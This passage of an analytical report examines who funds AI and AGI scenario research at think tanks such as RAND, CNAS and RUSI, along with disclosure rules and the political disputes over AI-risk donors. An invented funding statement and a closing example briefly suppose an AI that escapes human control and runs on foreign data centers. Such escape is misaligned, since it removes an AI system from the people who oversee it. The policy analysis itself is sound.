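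An author's profession also seems to matter. Barry Pavel, who led the eight-futures study, directs the National Defense Research Institute, the federally funded center that RAND runs for the Pentagon. His study did not use a Pentagon contract, but a career in defense strategy could easily lead someone to sort the futures by whether they strengthen the United States or its adversaries. The draft had sorted them by whether governance succeeded.

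The Canadian workshop is the clearest example of participants' own views affecting the findings. One group imagined that only the United States had a controllable superintelligence. Its members feared nuclear war and a permanent concentration of power, but some thought the system might solve all of the world's problems. When participants imagined China in the same position, they identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. The hosts and the technology were the same in both cases, but the participants, many of whom presumably worked for or with the government of an American ally, trusted the United States much more than China. That greater trust may have been justified, but it has little to do with who paid for the workshop.

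It is harder to tell whether funding explains the difference between two Washington organizations. SCSP (2025), the think tank that Eric Schmidt founded and funded, warned in a January 2025 memo that China had at least two national programs openly aiming for AGI while the United States had none. It complained that the Biden administration preferred "pilot programs" to moonshots. A year later, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion agreed that American strategy had to take China into account but cautioned against treating the competition as a simple race. Critics can easily attribute the memo to Schmidt's investments in AI. But RAND, which has different funders, also built Two Moonshots around a Chinese program to achieve AGI, so the idea was not unique to Schmidt.

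A funder's influence is easiest to see in the choice of institution and subject. In 2024, the year before the workshop, Cass-Beggs had co-written a proposal for an international convention on AI. CIGI had created his initiative to advance international governance, and Open Philanthropy described it in its grant summary as a project that fosters international cooperation. A funder who read that description could have guessed that the work would recommend more cooperation. This selection effect required no influence over the workshop or the report.

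Donors to the RAND center that produced Two Moonshots could be less sure what they would get. They could count on more research about AGI, but not on research that favored a particular policy. In Two Moonshots, some players wanted to speed up and others wanted a deal with China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who belong to the same center, advise the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* to become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever happens, rather than concentrate on winning the race to advanced AI or try to slow it down.

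## Disclosure rules and safeguards for independence

RAND says that its AGI center starts its own research and that donors and grantors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations." This promise doesn't cover donors' influence over which subjects the center can afford to study. Outsiders can't watch the center at work, so they have to judge the promise by what RAND publishes about its funding and by the rules it sets for its researchers.

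### Funding statements

RAND's statements about who pays for its AGI work became more informative during 2025. The most recent statement in the table below is from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), an economic model of when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent.

| Report | Published | Donors it names |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues, on eight AGI futures | July 2025 | None, only "RAND supporters" |
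| Kreps and colleagues, on the AGI race | September 2025 | Eight, including Jaan Tallinn |
| RAND, on the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma | 2025 | Seven, including Open Philanthropy |
| Sytsma, on economic dominance | 2026 | The same seven, with Open Philanthropy under its new name |

The last two reports have different authors and methods but name the same donors, so the list almost certainly describes who supports the center rather than who paid for each report. Longview, for example, may have paid for most of Sytsma's work or none of it.

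The statement also credits gifts "made or recommended by" the seven, so if one of them only recommended a gift, the actual donor may not be named.

Funders sometimes disclose more than RAND does. The page for the $6 million grant of August 2024, which Good Ventures also lists, names the RAND center that received it. Kreps and colleagues' papers came from the same center, before the AGI work had its own. A persistent reader can therefore trace the money to a center within RAND, but not to a particular paper.

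Other think tanks write simpler disclosure statements. The Federation of American Scientists names one funder for its January 2026 report on AGI and the workshop behind it: the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. CNAS (2025), a report on AI policy, acknowledges support only from Founders Pledge. A named funder can still apply pressure, but journalists know whom to ask about it.

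### Donor lists

RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, covers the whole organization and names clients, grantmakers and donors that provided at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025. It separates unrestricted gifts from "directed" ones, listing Tallinn's support as directed and money that Coefficient Giving recommended as unrestricted. So Tallinn's money apparently came with a purpose, but RAND doesn't say what it was.

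The list is hard to reconcile with the AGI reports. Four of the seven donors that Sytsma names (Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse) are missing from it. They may have given less than $100,000 that year, in another year, or through someone else. A fifth, DALHAP Investments, is listed among private-sector funders that commissioned projects, although the AGI reports credit it with gifts. This may only reflect how the list categorizes funders, but it matters whether DALHAP was a client or a donor because a client usually agrees on the research question, which a donor often doesn't do.

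Donor-advised funds make the original donor harder to identify. A donor puts money into an account at a charity such as Fidelity Charitable, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends who should get the money. RAND's list may then show only Fidelity Charitable. The list identifies Coefficient Giving as the adviser behind one gift from the National Philanthropic Trust, but shows no adviser for the trust's other gift.

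Many think tanks disclose no donors, and the lists that others publish are often incomplete. Brookings (2026) lists two anonymous donors who each gave between $1 million and $2 million in the second half of 2025. CSIS combines restricted project money with unrestricted support, so readers can't tell which gifts were for a specific project. By contrast, the Niskanen Center (2025), a Washington think tank, gives the exact amount, dates and program for each grant, such as $400,000 from the Carnegie Corporation for immigration work between April 2023 and March 2026. If RAND did the same, readers could at least see how much each donor gave for work on AGI.

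Foundations already expect this kind of openness from the groups they fund. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the staff of the Bradley Foundation, told a panel recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) that grant applications usually ask who else supports the applicant. He and his colleagues took the answers as reassurance or as a warning. He thinks readers deserve the same information and should treat it as relevant but not decisive, which seems right to me.

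### Peer review and conflict screening

RAND says on the web page for Predd and colleagues' Two Moonshots study that all its research reports go through peer review. Some reports name the reviewers. The RAND study of the prisoner's dilemma thanks Annie Liang, a professor at Northwestern University, and Scott Behmer, an economist at RAND. Liang is the more useful safeguard against a funder's influence because her job doesn't depend on RAND's donors.

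Good reviewers can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, which is often what a sponsor would get by insisting on a particular answer. They are much less likely to object to the choice of subject. Sytsma's model, for example, assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly, and it leaves out misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Sytsma explains these limits clearly. A reviewer could demand that explanation, but would be unlikely to tell an economist to study loss of control instead. The omission is also some evidence that AI-risk funders did not dictate the report, since loss of control is one of their main concerns.

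RAND doesn't promise peer review for everything it publishes. Frelinger and Mueller's paper on riding out the transition to AGI is in RAND's "expert insights" series, which RAND describes as perspectives on timely issues, with no mention of review. Mitre's testimony about AGI to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 drew on a RAND paper but came with a note that it was "not a research publication." Busy officials may well be more likely to read a short paper or hear testimony than to finish a long report.

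RAND also screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains staff to avoid them and requires staff to disclose them, according to RAND's *Research Integrity*. These measures work well for personal interests such as shares in a chipmaker, because RAND can give the work to someone else.

Federal rules require this kind of screening in health research. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) explains how RAND complies. The government can ask for a new lead researcher, restrict the funds or end the award, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Those rules don't cover an AI scenario that a private donor paid for, so readers depend on RAND to enforce its own policy.

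Screening individuals can't remove an institution's interest in its next gift. According to a copy of RAND's earlier standards that Liao (2006) posted on a blog, independence meant intellectual independence, "not financial independence, which RAND usually cannot claim." In its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), RAND tells researchers to report their sources of support and avoid conflicts of interest, but makes no similar admission.

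### Publication rights, refusals and mixed funding

A written right to publish probably protects a conclusion better than any other safeguard, because the researchers can enforce it. If the funder of the hypothetical $400,000 study objected to its advice to license AI developers, a center with that right could publish the advice anyway. Pentagon work at RAND's federal centers has weaker protection because it has to pass a release review. Even with a right to publish, researchers may still censor themselves because they worry about the next grant.

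Refusing a donor's money removes that worry, at least for that donor. Benoît Pelopidas, whose nuclear research program turns down money from both arms makers and disarmament campaigners, told the Quincy Institute panel that it also refuses money from the defense ministries of nuclear-armed states, including his own country, France. An equally strict rule for AI would exclude AI companies, defense ministries and AI-risk funders, which together pay for most of the scenarios discussed so far. Without public research grants or an endowment, a center that adopted this rule would become more dependent on the few donors it still accepted.

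A think tank with many funders can more easily withstand losing one. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, an organization that supports and studies think tanks, told the same panel that in a survey with 297 valid responses from 95 countries, a fifth of think tanks relied on a single donor for at least 80 percent of their money. She recommended a wider mix of donors but argued that the form of funding matters more than its source, because a series of short project grants can restrict a think tank's agenda even if each comes from a different donor.

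The number of funders can also mislead if it covers a whole organization rather than the program behind a report. RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, but its AGI reports name seven or eight, several of which share a concern about catastrophic AI. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says Brookings once told the group that no donor provided more than 5 percent of its funding. At a large think tank, that share could pay for an entire AI program.

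### How CNAS and RUSI protect their research

CNAS and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, both write about AI and security. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises the US government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI.

CNAS's rules focus on funding. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it sends every donor of $250 or more a letter stating that CNAS keeps control of its content. It also names these donors every year. CNAS refuses funds from social-welfare groups that engage mainly in politics and generally refuses anonymous gifts, with exceptions for individuals.

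RUSI's rules focus more on conduct. Its *Conflicts of Interest Policy* requires employees to report actual or potential conflicts in writing to the head of human resources, and those who hide one may face disciplinary or legal action. Its *Research Integrity Policy* commits RUSI to a national agreement on research standards. Its ethics policy allows findings that may make institutions uncomfortable if the public could benefit.

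The two think tanks differ most in how they describe funders' influence over research questions. RUSI's *Ethics Policy* acknowledges that funders "shape the broader research landscape" by setting objectives for their money, but forbids them to influence the integrity of specific research. CNAS promises to keep full control over content and to use donors' money "in accordance with their wishes." It can keep both promises if a donor only picks a topic, but a donor who asks for a study of how slow procurement endangers American troops has already supplied much of the argument. CNAS also offers corporate partners "opportunities to participate in select research initiatives," and the same page doesn't explain what participation involves. RUSI is more candid about the problem, but CNAS's letter gives its authors firmer support in a dispute.

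### What the law requires

American think tanks have no general duty to tell the public who funds them. They face narrower duties when they testify to Congress or work on behalf of a foreign government.

A House of Representatives rule requires nongovernmental witnesses to disclose federal grants, federal contracts and foreign-government payments related to the hearing's subject. The rule covers the previous 36 months and applies to the witness and any organization the witness represents, according to a form from House Science Committee Democrats. It does not cover private donors, so a RAND researcher could testify about an AGI study funded by Coefficient Giving without naming Coefficient Giving on the form, and a CNAS analyst could likewise leave out funding from Google.

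The rule has been easy to avoid even where it applies. POGO examined forms from three House committees between 2016 and 2018, when the reporting period was slightly different. Witnesses often read "related" narrowly. Those invited as individuals did not have to disclose their employer's funding, although much of their authority came from their employer's name. About 77 percent of nongovernmental witnesses before the Armed Services Committee had no form online, though the committee said it had not posted every form it received. POGO found no penalty for breaking the rule beyond possible criticism on the House floor. It also found no equivalent rule in the Senate, where Mitre later testified.

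The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who lobby or do public relations in the United States for foreign governments or political parties to register with the Justice Department. It exempts genuine academic and scientific work, and CNAS says it uses foreign money only for such work. Japan's defense ministry is one of RAND's clients, but paying for a study would not normally make RAND the ministry's agent. That could change if the ministry directed RAND to lobby Congress for a particular policy.

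Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, all aimed at foreign money. A bill from Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, would make charities disclose gifts above $10,000 from foreign governments and political parties, according to his office's *Gooden Introduces Bill to Expose Foreign Influence in U.S. Think Tanks, Nonprofits*. The *Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would treat some nonprofits with funding from "countries of concern" as foreign agents.

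A third bill, the *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026), has advanced further. The U.S. House Ways and Means Committee approved it in July 2026 and reported it to the full House in August. Its supporters mainly want to stop foreigners from using nonprofits to get around the ban on foreign donations to political committees, as the committee's *H.R. 9772, Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026) explains. As introduced, the bill would make nonprofits above a certain size report their total foreign contributions and the totals from each country of concern, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9772 (119th) Bill Overview*. A gift from Tallinn, who is Estonian, would be included in the first total but not identified separately. Independent Sector, an association of nonprofits, called even House passage "highly uncertain" in *House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup*.

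Coefficient Giving, Google and Northrop Grumman are all American, so these bills would reveal very little about who pays for scenarios of AI and war.

### Why these measures protect answers better than questions

A sponsor who wants to change a report's conclusion needs someone to agree to alter the text. A contract can forbid this, a reviewer can notice a weak argument, and an author can complain. But a sponsor who funds one question over another usually breaks no rule and leaves no altered draft. The researchers it rejected may never write their study, which would leave no report in which to disclose the decision.

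Safeguards can't ban this kind of choice without banning most research funding, so perspective filtering can continue even if every think tank follows its own rules. Long-term general funding would help if think tanks used it for questions their donors had not thought of. Funders could also publish short descriptions of the proposals they reject, with the applicants' permission, so outsiders could see what the funded research leaves out.

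A better funding statement would still make individual studies easier to judge. It should give the amount and form of the money, say who chose the question and the scenario, describe what the funder saw and changed, and name other funders with a stake in the advice. It can't reveal an author's self-censorship, and readers would need some way to check the statement, such as published comments. For the hypothetical $400,000 study, the statement might look like this:

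*Invented model funding statement*

> The Example Foundation, which mainly funds work to reduce risks from advanced AI, paid $300,000 of this study's $400,000 cost. Its grant was restricted to research on AI systems that escape human control. The institute paid the rest from unrestricted income. The foundation also provided 35 percent of the institute's AI budget this year. The foundation chose the subject, and the authors chose the question, the opening crisis and the players. An appendix describes two scenarios they rejected. The foundation read one full draft and sent 14 comments. The authors made four changes in response, one of them to a recommendation on licensing AI developers. The institute has published the comments and the authors' replies. The foundation had no right to edit, delay or block the study, or to reclaim its money because of the findings. The institute's research director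 chose two outside reviewers, neither of whom has received money from the foundation. The authors have no financial interest in the subject. Two cloud computing companies that could profit from the advice on backup data centers gave the institute $250,000 each this year, but neither saw a draft.

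## Public disputes over who funds AI security research

A funding statement as complete as the invented example would have settled some of the arguments that began in Washington in 2023 about AI-risk funding. Reporters had to piece the facts together from grant pages, staff biographies and remarks at internal meetings, and people still disagree about what those facts prove.

### The Horizon fellows

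In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The nonprofit trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them while they work in government or at think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described its fellowship program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible hosts until they find a mutual match. Horizon pays for the placement, which lasts a year or two, and most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000.

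Politico found fellows in the offices of the three senators who were leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licenses for companies that develop advanced AI. Others were at the Pentagon, the State Department, RAND and CSET.

Politico documented all of this well. The critics in its reporting also made a larger claim, that the fellows would turn Congress toward distant catastrophes, but this was a prediction. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, regardless of what they do there.

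Politico learned much less about what the fellows did. One senator's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, and a committee aide said another had worked largely on the law subsidizing chipmaking. The fellow most important to the critics' case worked in Blumenthal's office and had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

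Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while incubating the program.

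An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates these replies because it said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," though it also said that applicants did not need any particular worldview. Such an invitation can produce a selection effect even without screening, because people who share those interests are more likely to apply.

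Politico also raised the possibility of a financial motive. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would mainly burden large companies and so help smaller ones, but several experts disputed this. The two companies disagreed about licensing, so a funder would have had trouble finding a position on it that benefited both. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

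### RAND and President Biden's AI order

In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI-related gift to RAND, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, was promoting a detailed plan to license advanced AI. He emailed it to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar, and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep the plan and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed to Politico that Alstott had sent the email and explained that the plan was not final. This explanation is only partly satisfying, since dozens of aides had apparently already received the plan.

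That September, Alstott and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI's catastrophic risks. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Six weeks later President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government.

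Politico reported in December that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for the order, especially for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had told colleagues in October that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND therefore acknowledged contributing, and the dispute was about the extent of its contribution.

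RAND's influence on the order doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice. RAND said the gifts had no bearing on its recommendations, and Matheny had worried about emerging technology long before he joined RAND. The gifts probably gave people who already held these views more staff and time to promote them, which would affect policy even if no one changed a conclusion.

### Senator Cruz's questions

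Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), made the first inquiry from Congress. In September 2024 he wrote to Matheny, giving RAND two weeks to explain its part in the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and list its federal grants and contracts related to AI or misinformation. The letter was a request rather than a subpoena because Cruz's party was in the minority.

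Cruz pointed out that the order included all six policy recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. This is some evidence that RAND influenced the order, but the White House may already have wanted the same policies. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House, so the people writing the order may have shared their views before RAND sent anything.

Other parts of the letter were wrong or exaggerated. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and neither company controlled it. He described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Anthropic says Matheny left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz also treated the order as an attempt to censor Americans, and spent much of the letter on RAND's earlier research about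 misinformation.

Cruz sent similar letters to federal agencies about AI staff whose salaries came from outside organizations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) mentioned those letters but reported no findings from them, and Cruz's office did not respond to the Examiner's questions.

### The Washington Examiner's reporting

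The Examiner, a conservative news outlet, continued to cover the subject in 2025 and 2026. Its article on Horizon identified a fellow in the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The Examiner also reported facts suggesting that the network was less partisan than its critics claimed. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. Some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

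In the April 2026 article, the Examiner used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. At the time, Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding, and Moskovitz had just invested in Anthropic.

However, the records weaken the most obvious version of the charge, because taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work at the White House. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He also said President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The Examiner itself cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them. Many China hawks with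 no connection to Moskovitz also wanted the export limits.

A third article, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, covered the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of fellows who report for outlets such as NBC News and Bloomberg. Tarbell's largest donor was Open Philanthropy. The Examiner found that the fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation, but it did not compare them with other reporters on the same beat. Tarbell said that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. NBC disclosed one donor's support in a story involving that donor.

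The Examiner treated stories about AI-generated misinformation, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centers as evidence of the donors' influence. Two years earlier, Raji had feared that the same donors would draw attention away from misinformation and bias. Both complaints could be partly true, since donors' interests can change, but together they show how easily critics can attribute almost any coverage of AI's dangers to the influence of its funders.

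### The attacks of September 2026

Officials made the funding dispute a national political issue in September 2026, after Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others called for slower AI development. President Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and many AI-risk funders have ties to it. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, said organizations linked to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and were pushing for rules that would hurt American competitiveness. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

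News outlets made the charge more specific. Mizell (2026) relayed critics' claims of a coordinated campaign in a Fox News article, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. Two days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar case about Anthropic's supporters in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. In October, Wang (2026) went further in a student newspaper article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleging a "premeditated effort" by political committees, philanthropies and research groups to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

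Shared donors and friendships are good evidence of a network, but proving coordination would require further evidence, such as messages in which the groups agree on what to say and when. AI-risk funders have also always been open about wanting governments to take these dangers seriously.

The movement's defenders replied that it has no leader or single program. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI has, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Even if that is true, the complaint is about AI policy, a much smaller field in which the same donors matter more.

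The Pentagon's attacks could affect research even if they persuade nobody. Emil Michael, the under secretary who called the movement's ideology "dangerous," also approves the agreements that keep RAND's Pentagon research centers running. RAND's managers know he has this power, though no public evidence shows that he has used it to punish RAND for taking gifts from Coefficient Giving.

### The counter-charge

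Critics on the other side say that AI companies and their investors have bought far better access to the government. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played key roles in persuading Trump not to sign an executive order on AI. Sacks also co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) complained that the council's first appointees included only one scientist and that most of the others represented technology and cryptocurrency interests.

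Outside help with writing policy isn't unusual either. According to the Daily Herald, a group led by Jacob Helberg, with money from Peter Thiel's venture firm, helped draft the 2024 law to force a sale or ban of TikTok, then began preparing an executive order. Before that, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid a senior official in Biden's White House science office while he worked there, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022).

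These cases mostly show lobbying and access, and don't prove that a company changed a scenario study. However, they weaken any claim that only AI-risk donors supply the government with staff and drafts.

Some critics think effective altruism and the AI industry are too close to be real opponents. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too friendly with AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), writing from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accuses it of giving Silicon Valley's rich an excuse to hoard wealth.

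Williams's worry has some financial basis. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He would no longer profit personally, but his charity would have more to spend if Anthropic prospered. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on AI companies going public. A funder in that position could gain from the growth of an industry it wants to restrain, so it is hard to guess whether any bias would favor the industry or restraint.

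Congress may soon look harder at the industry's side. Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterms and will have subpoena power from January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists ties between the White House and the industry among the subjects lawmakers plan to investigate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has promised an inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Republicans have meanwhile pursued foreign money. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate an alleged China-linked campaign against American data centers (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). That dispute concerns different donors from those who funded RAND's AGI work.

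### How strong each case is

The best example for critics of the AI-risk donors comes from the fall of 2023, when Horizon, RAND and CSET had all received funding from Open Philanthropy. A senator could have had an aide whose salary Horizon paid, heard RAND and CSET testify at the same hearing, and then read an executive order that RAND had helped write. The senator might reasonably have counted the aide and the two witnesses as separate sources, and nobody was obliged to correct that impression. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would focus on AI only once and the best-organized group would win, a concern that applies even if every RAND and CSET analyst was honest.

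The donors' best defense is that Congress lacked expertise in AI. Few congressional aides understood the technology in 2023, and companies could pay engineers far more than the government could. Without philanthropic funding, senators would have depended more on lobbyists for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Zwetsloot said he would prefer permanent government experts, who would make programs like his unnecessary. Other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technical fellows on Capitol Hill. The lack of expertise is a strong argument for funding it, but a weaker one for relying so heavily on a single donor.

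The defenders can also point out that Politico, Cruz and the Examiner named people, dates and sums, but identified no conclusion that RAND, CSET or CNAS changed to please a donor. The critics might answer that they didn't need to, since they were mostly objecting to perspective filtering. But critics who accuse donors of "buying" alarm suggest that someone said what they didn't believe, and the public evidence doesn't support that.

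### Whether naming a funder lowers trust

Readers can also discount a study because of its funding when nobody has shown that the funder influenced it. The best experiment on this comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American internists short summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody as the funder.

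| Comparison | Odds ratio for willingness to prescribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Company funding, compared with no funder named | 0.68 | 0.49–0.94 |
| Company funding, compared with NIH funding | 0.52 | 0.37–0.71 |
| Low rigor, compared with medium rigor | 0.64 | 0.46–0.89 |
| High rigor, compared with medium rigor | 3.07 | 2.18–4.32 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less willing to prescribe the drug. If half of them would have prescribed it after an NIH-funded trial, a ratio of 0.52 means that about a third would have done so after a company-funded one. Naming a company as the funder reduced doctors' willingness to prescribe roughly as much as lowering the trial's quality from medium to poor.

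High rigor raised the doctors' opinion of a trial more than company funding lowered it, but they marked down company-funded trials by about the same amount at every level of rigor. Some suspicion was reasonable given what Cochrane found about sponsored trials, but it was less reasonable to doubt a trial's rigor because of its funder when the summary already described the methods.

The public reports similar attitudes. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 4,464 American adults, 58 percent said they trusted research less if an industry had funded it, and 57 percent said they trusted findings more when the researchers made their data public. The questions were general, and people may behave differently when reading an actual report.

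No published experiment appears to have tested whether naming the funder lowers trust in scenario studies or in work funded by AI-risk philanthropies. The loss of trust could be smaller for a foundation, which isn't selling a product, or larger, because readers can't check a scenario the way doctors can check a trial and because politicians have spent months attacking these donors by name. A useful experiment would give officials the same AGI scenario with Coefficient Giving, the Air Force, Google or no one named as the funder, then ask how much they trusted it and whether they would pass it on.

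The attacks of 2026 don't seem to have made the public less worried about AI. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and thought that anti-AI feeling had grown since the attacks began. But most people have never read a RAND scenario. The officials who do read them work for the administration that is attacking the donors, and someone at the Pentagon might hesitate to circulate even a good report if it lists Coefficient Giving as a funder.

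### Why attacking the funder doesn't refute the study

Suppose the hypothetical $400,000 study, paid for by an AI-risk funder, found that most of the foreign data centers could run for two days on backup generators, so cutting off their grid power would not stop the escaped AI quickly. An engineer could check that by looking at the fuel tanks. If the figure is right, the funder's motives don't change it, and an official who dismissed the study because of its sponsor would have a worse plan for the crisis.

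Knowing who funded a study is more useful for judging its choice of subject, but even there it is only a reason to look for another study with different backers, not evidence that an escape is unlikely.

Sacks's investments likewise don't show that he is wrong about regulation helping China. To answer him, someone would have to estimate how much a particular rule would slow American developers and whether Chinese companies would use the time to catch up.
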